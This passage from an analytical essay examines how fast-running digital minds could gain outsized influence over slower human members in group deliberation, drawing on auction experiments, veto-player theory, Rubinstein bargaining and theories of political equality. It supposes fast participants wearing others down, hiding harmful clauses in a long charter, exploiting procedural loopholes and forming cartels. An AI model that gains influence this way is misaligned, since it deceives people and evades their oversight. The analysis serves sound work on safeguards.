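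California has since changed its law. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), a June analysis of the bill, explains that it would exclude AI systems, autonomous agents and robots from the meaning of "person" in the laws on public meetings and records, and would let agencies use certain detection tools to determine whether AI was present. The bill's author cited the South Coast emails as a reason for it. Two advocacy groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected that the bill put up barriers to participation without doing much about fraud. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) records that it became law on 30 September 2026. Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) summarises the law as requiring comments at local meetings to come from real people.

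That remedy suits a public made up only of humans, but it would exclude digital minds from the deliberation even if they agreed to write no more than anyone else.

### An auction with people and machines

Field cases like these don't separate the effect of persistence from the effects of money, numbers and merit. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, isolated a war of attrition in an experiment with 1,395 people in the United Kingdom. Pairs of players competed in 30 live auctions for a prize of 100 points. Either player could raise the bid by five points at any moment, and only the player who was behind could stop. Both then paid their last bid, but only the higher bidder got the prize.

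Under these rules, a player who has bid 95 against a leading bid of 100 loses 95 by stopping but only five by bidding 105 and winning. The opponent then faces the same choice, so the bidding can keep rising. In 14 per cent of pairs, the average winning bid over the 30 rounds exceeded the prize's value.

Some participants faced another person, and others faced an AI that the researchers had trained either to imitate people or to play well against them. The researchers varied what they told participants about the opponent separately from who the opponent was, but everything they said was true. Telling people that they were or might be facing an AI trained to play optimally lowered the median price by 8.8 per cent of the prize. Telling them that the opponent was or might be human raised it by 6.7 per cent. Describing the opponent only as "an AI" had no detectable effect.

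Describing the machine opponent as an optimal player mainly made people less likely to raise their bid again when they were already ahead. It had no clear effect on how often they responded when behind, which is when a worn-down player would stop. There is therefore no clear evidence here that a reputation for optimal play makes opponents give up sooner. Ferraz and Houf had not planned this part of the analysis in advance, so the pattern may not hold up.

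The speed of an opponent's bids had no measurable effect on whether a player continued. A bid one standard deviation faster changed the chance of continuing by 0.2 percentage points. This result covers only speeds within the human range, whereas a mind at s = 1,000 could reply in under a millisecond. The researchers built the machines to respond at a human pace, and a typical machine bid took 1.07 seconds, compared with 0.68 seconds for a human opponent.

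The experiment also left out the unequal budgets that make speed dangerous in the model. Both players spent points at the same rate to bid, and each bid took only a click. Nobody has run a test of exhaustion, in which each raise would require work, such as answering a question, and one player could do that work a thousand times faster. The slow player might give up early because the contest looked hopeless, or might refuse to give up out of anger.

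Some pairs escaped the trap by taking turns to win at a low price. Both players finished ahead in 15 per cent of pairs of two people, but in only five per cent of pairs with a machine. The machines had learned from human players who seldom took turns this way, and Ferraz and Houf note that other machines keep cooperating when designed to. In a deliberation, the equivalent would be an agreement on how many rounds of objection each side gets. A fast participant would give up its main advantage under such an agreement, so the slow members probably need to secure it before the argument starts.

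### Who leaves first

People leave when they don't expect another hour to be worth their time, so the first to leave are those with the least free time and those who each have little at stake, even if together they have a great deal. Wagner makes this point about pollution. A rule may give millions of people slightly cleaner air while a few companies pay for it, and only the companies find it worth reading the hundredth technical appendix.

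How much this changes the result depends on whether members with more free time tend to hold different opinions from those with less. Suppose 100 slow members are deciding what share of a resource to leave untouched, and the group adopts the average view of those still taking part.

| Members | Hours a week each can spare | Average share they want |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 40% |
| 30 | 15 | 50% |
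| 20 | 40 | 70% |

With everyone present, the average is 49 per cent. If keeping up takes 10 hours a week, the first 50 members drop out and the average rises to 58. If it takes 20 hours, only the last 20 members remain and the average is 70, although nobody has changed their mind. Adding to the workload would therefore help a fast participant who wanted 80 per cent and hurt one who wanted 20. A fast participant has time to read everything the members write, so it could work out in advance whether more work would help or hurt it.

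If members' free time is unrelated to their opinions, the average opinion of those who stay will be close to that of the whole group, and a fast participant will gain much less from wearing others down. It would still benefit from having fewer people who could spot a bad clause. Members who leave might also keep their votes, in which case driving them out of the discussion would not by itself decide the outcome.

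Absent members can appoint someone to stay for them, as citizens in effect do when they support an environmental group. Sixteen members who can each spare half an hour a day could take over one colleague's other duties so that the colleague could argue full-time. But if each objection takes an hour to answer, that colleague could still answer only eight a day, and might come to see the question as full-time negotiators do. The 20 members with 40 hours to spare would be poor substitutes for the first 50 unless those 50 could choose and replace them.

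Stricter identity checks can make the problem worse. Dylan Plummer, a campaign adviser at the Sierra Club, told Planning Magazine that new safeguards against fake comments would discourage real people from commenting. A ten-minute identity check would use up a third of the time of someone who has half an hour a day, while a fast participant would finish it in six-tenths of a second.

Wagner suggests that courts reviewing a rule could defer to the agency more if a balanced range of groups had participated vigorously, and less if only one side had. A deliberating group could apply the same idea by recording who is still active at each stage. If half the slow members stopped replying, the chair could suspend new objections until those members caught up or named someone to speak for them.

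## Votes, vetoes, patience and fast rivals as limits on speed

A member who has dropped out of a discussion can still vote, and a fast participant's vote counts no more than theirs, however long it has thought about the question. Speed can change the result only by changing what the group votes on or how other members vote. In a group of 80 slow members and 20 fast ones, the slow members win every vote on which 51 of them agree.

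Equal votes protect slow members much less once they are in the minority. They may then want a veto.

### What a veto protects

In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) uses the term "veto player" for any person or body whose agreement a change requires. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president are all veto players, although two-thirds majorities in both chambers can override a presidential veto. A deliberating group could make its slow members a collective veto player by requiring every proposal to win a majority among them as well as in the whole group.

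Using a veto doesn't require winning an argument, so a slow member who cannot find the flaw in a proposal can still refuse it. But a proposer can keep submitting harmful proposals until one gets through. Suppose the slow members veto 99 per cent of the proposals that would harm them. Somebody who submits 100 such proposals then has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. If each proposal takes a month's work at human speed, a fast participant can write all 100 in 16 hours. A rule against returning to a rejected subject within a year would remove most of this advantage.

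The protection a veto gives also depends on the status quo, as in the setter model. Suppose the median slow member wants to leave 45 per cent of a resource untouched, and a fast participant who wants to leave 80 per cent makes the only proposal. The same veto limits the result to 50 per cent if the status quo is 40, but allows 80 if the status quo is zero.

### Action outside the forum

People who dislike the status quo gain nothing from a rule that preserves it. Tsebelis calls this a tautology and is surprised by how often people ignore it. Suppose no rule yet limits the use of the resource, and none of it has been used. The slow members want to keep 45 per cent, while the fast members want to keep only 10 and have enough votes to block a limit. If companies allied with the fast members use up one percentage point a day during the debate, 10 per cent remains after 90 days. The slow members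 still have their veto, but they can only use it to block a decision, not to impose the limit they want.

Mining and fishing depend on machines and boats, so faster thinking speeds them up only a little. A fast participant can do much more when the work is writing and calculating. Over a weekend, it has five and a half subjective years to build the software that will hold everybody's records, or to draft thousands of contracts that assume a particular outcome. By Monday, some members may find it easier to accept what it has built than to start again.

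Bostrom and Shulman describe a much larger version of this problem. A society with access to unclaimed resources in space could grow far larger than societies without that access, which would eventually be powerless against it in a conflict. They think a race to grow to that point is more likely than a damaging early attack. A veto over the text of a charter would do little for the societies left behind. Winning such a race would take energy, materials and rockets as well as fast thinking.

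Others can also get around a veto by changing the procedure. When François Mitterrand was president of France and his opponents held the majority in parliament, he refused to sign their government's ordinances, a kind of decree. According to Tsebelis, the majority then introduced the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. A fast participant could search all of a group's rules for a route like this within minutes.

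Tsebelis adds that when a political system cannot produce change, judges or officials may make the rules themselves. If a group puts a fast participant in charge of its administration, that participant could rule on thousands of individual cases while the members block each other's general rules, and those rulings would together form a policy nobody had voted on.

Vetoes also give people a reason to abolish them. By custom, the governments in the European Union's Council of Ministers used to decide unanimously, so each had a veto. The Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting in 1987. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and Europe completed its single market within five years. Fast members who experienced each blocked month as 82 years would have a strong motive to seek similar reform, so a veto for slow members should also cover any change to the veto itself. The veto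 works best with a standstill, an agreement that nobody will act on the disputed matter until the group has decided. Somebody fast enough to notice breaches would have to monitor the standstill.

### Bargaining when either side can refuse

Even if both sides can refuse any deal, they still have to settle how to divide what they gain by agreeing. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model of this problem in which two participants take turns proposing how to divide a prize. Either can refuse as often as they like, but the prize loses value for both while they delay.

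Call the fast participant player 1 and the slow one player 2. Write r for the fraction of the prize's value that a participant loses per day of waiting, and Δ for their response time, the number of days they need to make a counter-offer after refusing an offer. Let F be the share that the fast participant keeps when it proposes, and S the share that the slow one keeps when they propose. If the slow participant refuses an offer, they can get S after a delay of Δ₂, which costs them a fraction r₂Δ₂ of it. The fast participant therefore offers them exactly what S would be worth after that delay, and the slow participant reasons in the same way:

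1 − F = S(1 − r₂Δ₂)

1 − S = F(1 − r₁Δ₁)

Solving the two equations for very short delays gives

fast participant's share = r₂Δ₂ / (r₁Δ₁ + r₂Δ₂)

If both bargainers respond equally quickly, the response times cancel and the share is r₂/(r₁ + r₂). Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) give this result in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* and conclude that "it always pays to be more patient".

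Speed could affect response time, patience or both. Suppose the slow participant takes a day to respond and loses 0.001 per cent of the prize's value per day.

| Effect of running at s = 1,000 | Fast participant's loss per day | Its response time | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| It only responds faster | 0.001% | 86 seconds | 99.9% |
| It only becomes more impatient, because each day feels like 1,000 | 1% | 1 day | 0.1% |
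| Both | 1% | 86 seconds | 50% |

If both participants had equal time, they would respond equally quickly and be equally patient, so each would get half of the prize. A fast participant that differs only in responding faster therefore gains control over almost all of the other half, even though the slow one can veto every offer.

The slow participant would lose only 0.001 per cent of the prize's value by waiting a day to make a counter-offer. In the model, this tiny loss leads to a lopsided division because nothing else influences the players. Real people also care about fairness. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, in which players lost different amounts by delaying, found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. It fitted the results with a model in which players tend to refuse unfair offers. A slow participant offered a thousandth of the prize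 would probably refuse it.

The prediction also applies only to two participants. Binmore and colleagues describe a version with three players who must all agree, in which any division can be an equilibrium as long as each round of delay reduces the prize's value to each player by no more than half.

### Reading time and outside options

The formula assumes that slow participants can accept an offer as soon as it arrives, but they have to read it first. Suppose this takes R days. A fast participant that refuses an offer then has to wait R days before the slow one can accept its counter-offer. If the two are equally patient and the fast one's own reading and writing take almost no time,

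fast participant's share = Δ₂ / (R + Δ₂)

In this model, reading slowly strengthens the slow participant's position, but writing slowly weakens it. A slow participant who needs two days to read an offer and two days to write one gets half the prize, while one who reads an offer in 20 minutes but needs 160 hours to write a counter-offer gets only 0.2 per cent.

A compulsory waiting period reduces the fast participant's advantage, as slow reading does. Suppose nobody may accept an offer until it has been open for a week, and the slow participant needs one more day to write a counter-offer. A refusal by the fast participant then delays agreement by seven days, and a refusal by the slow one delays it by eight. The fast participant's share falls from 99.9 to 53 per cent.

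A fixed timetable can entirely remove the advantage of speed. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, imagines Aruna selling a house to Mohan when they can communicate only once a day, say at 8:30 each morning. Even if Aruna were a thousand times faster, she would still have to wait until the next morning to answer. The slower side then gets a worse deal only if it is in more of a hurry. Aruna would accept as little as £50,000 and Mohan would pay up to £70,000, so if they were equally patient, they would probably settle on £60,000. If Mohan desperately needed a house and Aruna could wait, the price might be £69,000.

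Either side may also have an outside option, meaning something it can get without an agreement. According to Binmore and colleagues, this makes no difference unless the option is worth more than what its owner would get by bargaining. When it is, the owner gets what the option is worth and the other side gets the rest. A slow participant who expected 0.1 per cent of the prize would get 30 per cent if they could get that much elsewhere. But if both sides expected half and the fast one could get 80 per cent by acting alone, the slow one would get 20 per cent. The fast participant's ability to act alone would therefore change the deal even if it never did so.

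### A mind that can pause

The 0.1 per cent result applies to a fast mind that stays awake between offers and dislikes every subjective day of waiting. A digital mind that pauses between offers avoids that wait and, like the slow participant, is harmed only by delay in the outside world. It is therefore as patient as the slow participant but responds a thousand times faster, so it gets 99.9 per cent unless reading time or a timetable prevents this.

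Being able to pause would matter a great deal for a mind that paid rent on its hardware. Binmore and colleagues consider players who each lose a fixed amount, rather than a percentage, for every day of bargaining. When the players make offers on the same timetable, the one with the lower daily cost gets all or nearly all of the prize, however small the difference in cost. A fast mind that had to keep its hardware running while it waited could therefore lose almost everything to a slow participant with lower expenses.

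A risk that the talks might collapse would help a fast mind even if it could not pause. Muthoo gives the example of two firms dividing the returns from a technology that an outsider might make obsolete at any moment. Most of the negotiation is spent waiting for the slow participant to prepare replies, so their refusals create most of the risk. The formula adds the daily chance of collapse to both participants' values of r. If that chance equals the slow participant's daily loss from waiting, a fast mind that is impatient in subjective time gets two-thirds of the prize instead of half. If the chance is ten times as large, it gets 92 per cent.

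Pausing could also make a threat credible. A fast participant might send a final offer and switch itself off for a month, with no way for anyone to wake it. Slow participants can commit themselves too. Muthoo mentions governments that make public promises before trade talks to make backing down harder. If both sides commit to incompatible demands, the result may be deadlock or a long delay.

In these calculations the participants take turns, but real negotiators can choose when to speak. Perry and Reny, in *A Non-cooperative Bargaining Model with Strategically Timed Offers*, allow this and find that the outcomes still resemble Rubinstein's if players can react to each other's offers almost instantly. A slow participant cannot react that quickly, which is another reason to prefer a timetable.

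### When fast participants want different things

A second fast participant can greatly improve a slow member's terms. Suppose a slow member's support is worth 10 to one fast participant and 6 to another, measured in the concessions they can offer. If the slow member could deal only with the first, they would get just 0.01 under the 99.9 per cent result. With both competing, the slow member should get at least 6, because the second participant would outbid any lower offer. Binmore and colleagues use the same reasoning for a seller with two possible buyers, but warn that the results of such bargaining depend heavily on who can talk to whom, and when.

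The two fast participants could avoid this competition by agreeing to share the gains. A negotiation that lasted 12 hours for them would take 43 seconds of ordinary time. Bostrom and Shulman similarly argue that companies could use better coordination technology to form cartels and obstruct the wider cooperation needed to regulate them. They think AI would help enforce agreements but are less sure how much it would help people reach them, so rivals with strongly opposed aims might still fail to agree.

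Rivals also have a reason to expose each other's mistakes, but only on questions that divide them. Twenty fast participants could spend months of subjective time correcting each other's claims about the resource, then vote together to halve the reading period or reserve more electricity for computing.

Tsebelis explains why adding more fast participants may not solve this. If two veto players are at different points on a line, any change they both prefer to the status quo is also an improvement for anyone between them. Giving that person a veto therefore blocks nothing new, and Tsebelis says the other two "absorb" it. Suppose the reading period is 30 days, and one fast veto player wants to cut it to one day while another wants three. A third fast veto player who wants two days adds no protection, but a slow one who wants to keep 30 days could stop the change.

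Two fast participants copied from the same person would probably make poor rivals. Hanson calls all the copies of one original person a clan, and expects clans to discourage their members from arguing or competing with each other. A slower digital mind with different aims might be a more useful rival. Hanson expects emulations' speeds to cluster at levels about eight times apart, so the next level below s = 1,000 would be around 125. A mind at that speed would have about ten subjective years in a 30-day consultation. It could not keep up with everything a faster opponent wrote, but it could study the main proposal far more thoroughly than a human could.

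### Evidence that takes calendar time

Thinking faster does not speed up the natural processes that some disagreements are about. Suppose members disagree about whether a stock of fish regrows by two or three per cent a year, and the weather shifts the annual figure with a standard deviation of two percentage points. After n years of measurement, the average has a standard error of 2/√n points. It takes 16 years to reduce this to half a point, at which a one-point difference begins to stand out. A fast participant can design better measurements and search old records for useful data, but must wait as long as everyone else for each new year's data. Measuring 16 stocks for one year would be an equivalent substitute only if the weather affected each stock independently and all the stocks had the same underlying growth rate.

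While the group waits for results, slow members can read and discuss, which removes much of their disadvantage in preparation. The disadvantage may return when the results arrive, because a fast participant can publish a detailed interpretation within minutes. The group can reduce it by agreeing beforehand which results would support which conclusion.

People also learn about a policy by living under it. They may support a rule in theory and resent it after five years, and argument cannot fully replace that experience. Fast minds could shorten some trials by running them among themselves. At s = 1,000, a community of emulations could live under a constitution for 20 subjective years in just over a week. The trial would provide good evidence about emulations, but weaker evidence about people who have bodies, raise children and cannot pause. Slow members would also have to rely on others' reports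 of it.

Fast minds may gain even less from their speed when they need slow members to trust them. To be 95 per cent confident that a fast participant breaks fewer than one in 20 of its important promises, a slow member would have to see it keep 59 in a row. If one falls due each month, this takes almost five years. The fast participant could keep 59 small promises in an afternoon, but this would not justify the same trust, because a participant that planned to break an important promise would keep the small ones too.

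Inspection might build trust sooner. Bostrom and Shulman point out that people would have difficulty verifying that an AI is trustworthy even when it is, and that experts who had verified it might struggle to convince everyone else. They suggest a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces the terms of agreements between parties of unequal skill. The less skilled party would design it and the more skilled one would inspect it, because a party that cannot detect hidden functions should not have to accept the other's design. The same arrangement suits unequal speeds. Slow members could spend a year building the enforcer, and the fast participant could study it for eight subjective hours in 29 seconds. The arrangement fails if the slow members cannot build a good enough enforcer.

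### Decades between meetings

A fast participant that stays awake between monthly meetings lives through 82 subjective years from one to the next. Few people would expect to hold the same opinions after that long. If a mind's view of the right share to leave untouched changes at random, with a standard deviation of two percentage points over a subjective year, then in a month a slow member's view would typically move by about half a point and the fast participant's by 18 points. A fast participant that joined because it wanted 80 per cent might want 60 by the time it won.

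This is a particular problem for a fast mind that represents slow people. After a month of their time, it has spent longer away from them than most of them have been alive. It may remember their instructions perfectly but have forgotten why they cared, or it may have come to see their concerns as ones from its distant youth. Its allies have a similar problem, because if it promises on Monday to do something on Friday, it will be 11 years older by then.

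The simplest remedy is for a representative to pause whenever it has no work to do. Regular contact with the people it represents also helps, although at s = 1,000 a daily conversation happens only once every 2.7 subjective years. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states of a digital mind could approve or veto later modifications to it. A group could extend this to ordinary changes of opinion by waking the copy that a representative saved on its first day and asking whether it still recognises its own aims in its successor's views. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save a copy at least every five subjective minutes, which is every 0.3 seconds at s = 1,000. However, an early copy might reject a view that its successor had adopted for good reasons, or the successor might have had decades to work out how to persuade it.

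Hanson expects old emulations to become inflexible, but this may happen later than the one subjective century he gave in the interview. *The Age of Em* puts it within a few subjective centuries. Three would last about 110 days at s = 1,000, which is enough time for a consultation but not for a long reflection. Slow members might also benefit from this ageing, since Hanson expects older emulations to lie less and to be more trusting and agreeable.

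A group could let a fast participant retire to a slow speed, which Hanson thinks would be very cheap, and give its seat to a fresh mind. If the successor needed five subjective years to study what its predecessor had learned, the handover would take less than two days. The fast participants would then show little rigidity, but slow members would have to get to know someone new every few months.

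## Whether greater influence through speed is unfair

Even if a group adopted every safeguard described so far, its fast participants could still have more influence than the slow ones. Whether that is unfair to them depends on what political equality requires. Philosophers who agree that it requires giving everyone a vote disagree about much of what else it requires.

### Better reasons

One defence of giving fast minds more influence is that they may be right. A participant who has studied a question for 82 subjective years will sometimes notice something nobody else has, and a group that ignores that insight will decide worse. Méndez (2014), in *Equal Opportunity and Good Democratic Outcomes*, starts from the premise that better outcomes require some participants to have more influence than others. A well-known ideal of public debate also allows unequal influence. As *Democratic Equality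 beyond Deliberation* describes it, each speaker's influence should match the strength of the reasons they give.

A fast participant with better reasons would then deserve more influence, but only by persuading others who have judged those reasons for themselves. The ideal does not justify influence gained when a text passes because nobody had time to read it. Knowing more also does not give anyone the right to decide. A doctor may know best what a patient should eat but still has no right to dictate the patient's meals. The philosopher David Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy".

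### Living longer under the same decision

Fast participants also spend more subjective time living under the group's decisions. If a rule makes life unpleasant for ten calendar years, a participant running at 1,000 times human speed experiences 10,000 years of it.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose, without arguing for it, a principle that would make this difference count: when the duration of an experience matters morally in its own right, the relevant duration is subjective. They ask how long an emulation should spend in prison if a court sentences it to four years. At s = 1,000, four calendar years would last 4,000 subjective years, while four subjective years would be over in 35 hours. They also ask whether it is more urgent to relieve a fast AI's pain than a human's, since the AI suffers more of it during each second of delay.

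Shulman and Bostrom apply the same idea to well-being, using subjective years to measure what a digital mind gains from a longer life. In *Desire, time and ethical weight*, Bostrom (2006) also measures the duration of desires in subjective time.

The time spent waiting for a decision is a weaker ground for complaint, because a digital mind can pause. Pausing still has a drawback if its friends are fast and keep running, since they will live through decades without it. They can avoid this by all pausing together.

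### Whether felt duration matters in itself

In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen (2023) argues that no plausible account of what makes time feel longer gives that feeling any importance in itself. Mistaken beliefs about how long an experience lasted clearly don't matter, since someone who thinks six minutes of pain lasted five has still had six. For felt duration to matter, the experience itself would have to differ, and Mogensen examines two theories of how.

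According to the cognitivist theory, events seem slow when a person's thoughts run fast relative to them. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour remembered the few seconds before the car stopped as lasting about five minutes. But a pain is not worse merely because a person has more thoughts while it lasts. Faster thinking might draw attention toward the pain or away from it, and so make it hurt more or less, but that would be a change in intensity.

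On the other theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event with more frames feels longer. More frames might make a pain worse by catching brief peaks that fewer frames would average out. If badness rises with the square of intensity, a pain of 8 followed by a pain of 2 scores 68, but averaging them into two pains of 5 lowers the score to 50. A steady pain has no peaks, so extra frames would not make it worse.

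Alternatively, each frame might be a short burst of pain with nothing felt in between, so that more frames fill more of the gaps. If a burst lasts x milliseconds and a gap lasts y, and the bursts keep their length, filling every gap multiplies the pain by

1 + y/x

This would make pain a thousand times worse at s = 1,000 only if ordinary people were conscious for about a minute of each 16-hour day. Even then, the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time.

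Many people find a thought experiment more persuasive than either theory. In it, engineers record everything that happens in a woman's nervous system throughout her life, then simulate it at different speeds. One run takes decades and another less than an hour, but each contains the same experiences, and the simulated woman cannot tell which run she is in. All these lives therefore seem equally good for her.

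Mogensen replies that experiences can differ in value even if nobody having them could tell them apart. Suppose a mind with almost no memory feels a steady pain, for one second in one case and two seconds in another. Each instant t of the shorter pain feels the same as instant 2t of the longer one, yet the longer pain is surely worse.

A reader of *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's summary of the paper, raised a good objection. Slowing a computer's clock only lengthens the pauses between its steps, and a pause in which nothing happens seems to matter no more than a period of unconsciousness. If so, the slow simulation contains no more pain than the fast one, and a fast mind fits more pain into each hour.

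Mogensen does not claim certainty, and warns against mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight. *Do Smaller Animals Have Faster Subjective Experiences?* suggests that someone who cared about both subjective and objective time might consider a mind eight times as important if it ran ten times as fast. Even someone who gave subjective time only a 10 per cent chance of being the right measure, and averaged over the two possibilities, would count a minute's pain at s = 1,000 about a hundred times as heavily as a human's.

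### From larger stakes to more votes

A fast participant may have a large stake in a decision whichever side is right about felt duration. Mogensen's argument is about pleasure and pain, but decisions also affect what people manage to do. A fast participant barred from research for a month would lose 82 years of work, and it could object because of its interest in that work, however long the month felt.

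Stronger interests do not automatically bring more votes. An ill person has a stronger claim to a hospital bed than a healthy person, but nobody gives ill people extra votes on the hospital's budget. Shulman and Bostrom likewise distinguish a being that can benefit more than a human from one with a higher moral status, whose interests would count for more than a human's equal interests.

Some proposals would weight votes by something like stakes. *Age-Weighted Voting* would give people aged 18 to 27 six times the basic voting weight and those aged 48 to 57 three times, roughly following life expectancy. If a group weighted votes by remaining subjective years instead, a new emulation that runs a thousand times faster than a human and retires after a subjective century would have about twice as many active years ahead of it as a 30-year-old human. That would justify two votes, not a thousand.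 The proposal is meant to make politics more long-term, which might even count against such an emulation, because its career at full speed ends in 36 calendar days.

Hanson expects one vote per emulation to work badly and thinks weighting votes by speed looks feasible. This would remove a reason to make copies, because a thousand copies at human speed would get no more votes than one mind running at 1,000 times human speed. But in a group of 80 members at human speed and 20 at 1,000 times that speed, the fast members would hold 99.6 per cent of the votes. Since speed costs money, the system would also come close to selling votes.

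It would also require intrusive monitoring, as Hanson acknowledges. Officials would have to know how fast each mind ran all year, because otherwise a mind could speed up just for the count. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital inspector that could make this less intrusive. It would examine a private computer, report any violation and then forget everything else it saw.

Shulman and Bostrom's simpler answer to copying is to make people share their vote with any copies they create. A thousand copies would then have one vote between them, the same as one fast mind, and slow members would keep their majority.

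Li (2022) points out that John Rawls thought limits on one person, one vote could be consistent with justice. But Rawls required anyone defending such limits to be able to justify them to the people with less say, and it would be hard to convince slow members who would hold 0.4 per cent of the votes.

### A charter nobody had time to check

Suppose a fast participant submits a 400-page charter on the use of a reservoir. Two clauses, 200 pages apart, together let holders of old contracts drain the reserve in a dry year. A slow participant would need 60 working days to find this, but the consultation lasts 30 days. The other fast participants could find it in half an hour, but they hold old contracts and keep quiet. The charter passes by 70 votes to 30, with 50 of the 80 slow participants in favour.

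Ronald Dworkin distinguished political impact from political influence. A person's impact is the difference they can make through their own vote, while their influence includes the difference they make by getting others to vote as they do. Everyone had the same impact on the charter. Dworkin did not think democracy should also aim for equal influence, because a group would have to discourage its most persuasive members from persuading anyone. He did object to unequal influence when it came from an unjust distribution of wealth, so his view of the fast participant's influence would depend partly on who had paid for its hardware.

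He could also object to what the charter does. Josse's *Dworkin and Political Equality* explains that Dworkin's theory rests on equal concern for all citizens, which could apply either to the results of political institutions or to their procedures. Judged by its results, a charter that lets a few people drain everyone's reserve fails, no matter how fair the vote was.

Jack Knight and James Johnson want people to have an equal opportunity to influence decisions as well as equal votes, and would equalise the resources that participants may use in deliberation. Subjective time is such a resource, and the slow members had a thousandth as much of it as the fast ones. On this view the procedure was unfair, for much the same reason that the result counts as control under the equal-time comparison. The slow members would not have this complaint if they had had as many subjective years as the fast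 ones and still missed the two clauses.

The 30-day limit applied to everybody, but identical rules may not be enough for fairness. Moscrop and Warren, in *When is Deliberation Democratic?*, look for both equal opportunities to participate and equity in processes and outcomes. A shared deadline gives members the same formal rights, but it isn't equitable if only some of them can give a proper answer in time.

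Wodak (2024) defends a more demanding view, that political equality consists in equal influence itself. On this view, a fast participant who won every argument for ten years would be a problem even if everyone else had unlimited time to reply. Knight and Johnson could accept such a record if the others had a real chance to change the outcomes.

Republican philosophers, most prominently Philip Pettit, start from the idea of domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's life at will, whether or not they ever do. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness could end at any moment. In the case of the charter, republicans would object that the fast participant could have put almost anything on those 400 pages. The objection would hold even if the text had no flaws and the slow members would have approved every clause after reading it. Control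 through speed would then be zero, but the slow members would still have depended on the fast participant's goodwill.

More reading time would reduce that dependence, and so would a power to suspend the charter once somebody found the flaw. By the same reasoning, if slow members own the computers that fast members run on and can switch them off at will, they dominate the fast members, even if they treat them well. Republicans would want rules that neither side could set aside alone.

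### Speech limits and campaign finance

A group could also restrict what fast participants publish. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest limits of this kind on freedom of thought and reproduction as well as speech, and compare them to campaign finance law. A billionaire who buys every advertising slot takes away nobody's vote but leaves other candidates unheard, and a participant who writes 8 million words a day could leave other participants unheard in the same way.

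The law on campaign money, used here as a comparison, is disputed. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court upheld limits on gifts to candidates, because gifts can corrupt, but struck down limits on campaign spending. It rejected the idea of restricting some people's speech to increase the relative influence of others. Britain does cap election spending. Anyone who agrees with the American court about money has reason to reject the same argument for limiting fast participants. The court's worry about corruption does not apply to a long memorandum, because readers don't owe its author a favor. The worry applies more when a fast participant does a week's work for each slow member and then asks for their votes.

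Critics could also object that money is separate from the person who spends it, while speed is part of how a mind works. A speed limit would therefore restrict thinking itself, which a spending cap does not. A page limit is easier to defend because everybody can keep to it without changing how fast they think. But it might still exclude a long argument that would have changed people's minds, and listeners would lose as much as the speaker.

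Bostrom and Shulman also suggest protecting listeners by having people meet extremely persuasive AIs only through special interfaces or with help from a guardian AI. The speaker could then publish freely, but whoever built the guardian would gain some of the power that a summary's author has. They also warn that campaign finance laws are based on the assumption that people coordinate poorly, and may need revision when that changes. Twenty fast participants with a limit of ten pages each could divide a 200-page case among themselves in moments. A single limit for the whole group would prevent this, but members who merely happened to agree would object to sharing it.

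Even a justified restriction may call for compensation. Bostrom and Shulman think society may owe compensation to misaligned AIs, those whose goals differ from what people intended, if it restricts them for public safety. A fast participant that has done nothing wrong but gives up speaking time seems to have at least as good a claim.

### A right to real time

Running at a different speed from everyone else can also harm the fast mind. Sandberg (2014) argues in *Ethics of brain emulations*, in a passage quoted in Hanson's blog post *Random Rights Are Bad*, that signal delays and the slowness of biological humans would cut a very fast emulation off from much of the outside world. Human rights mostly concern dealings with other people and institutions, so he concludes that emulations need access to real-time interaction to enjoy those rights. He also asked whether an emulation has a right to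 live in real time, in a talk reported in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*

Hanson objects that rights of this kind remove options. Hardware costs rise with speed, so if every emulation had to be able to run at human speed, one designed to run a thousand times slower would cost about a thousand times as much, and people would create far fewer slow emulations. He adds that the same reasoning would forbid humans to live in remote places. Readers replied that a right can be optional, and that letting people live in isolation is different from forcing them to.

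An optional right to real time would place little burden on a fast participant and would not oblige anyone else to slow down. But slow members might want meetings where everyone must run at human speed. Such meetings would stop a fast participant from planning its replies during pauses in the conversation, but not from spending subjective years preparing beforehand.

How much a fast mind loses by slowing down depends on what will end its career. An emulation that ages only with use can spend a year at human speed without losing any of its subjective century; it just finishes later. But if an emulation runs 1,000 times faster than a human and has hardware for only one calendar year, spending that year at human speed means losing 999 of its 1,000 subjective years. A rule that slowed fast members throughout a long inquiry would therefore need a much stronger justification than one that slowed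 them for an hour's meeting.

### What remains in dispute

None of these positions makes it wrong to think quickly, and most allow a fast participant to persuade people with reasons those people have had time to check. Each gives some ground for objecting to the reservoir charter, although Dworkin's depends on what the charter does or who paid for the speed. They disagree about a fast participant that always wins fairly, which troubles only those who want equal influence, and about one that could abuse its position but never does, which troubles republicans most.

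Subjective time and clock time also lead to different limits on how much delay the slow members may impose. Suppose 80 slow members ask for another 30 days, and 20 members who run a thousand times faster stay awake. In subjective time, the fast members wait a combined 1,640 years and the slow ones less than seven. In clock time, the fast members' total is only 1.6 years. The choice of measure could therefore decide whether the request is reasonable, unless the fast members agree to pause. Pausing does much less to settle what they are owed under a rule that lasts for decades, because they could avoid living under the rule only by missing those decades.
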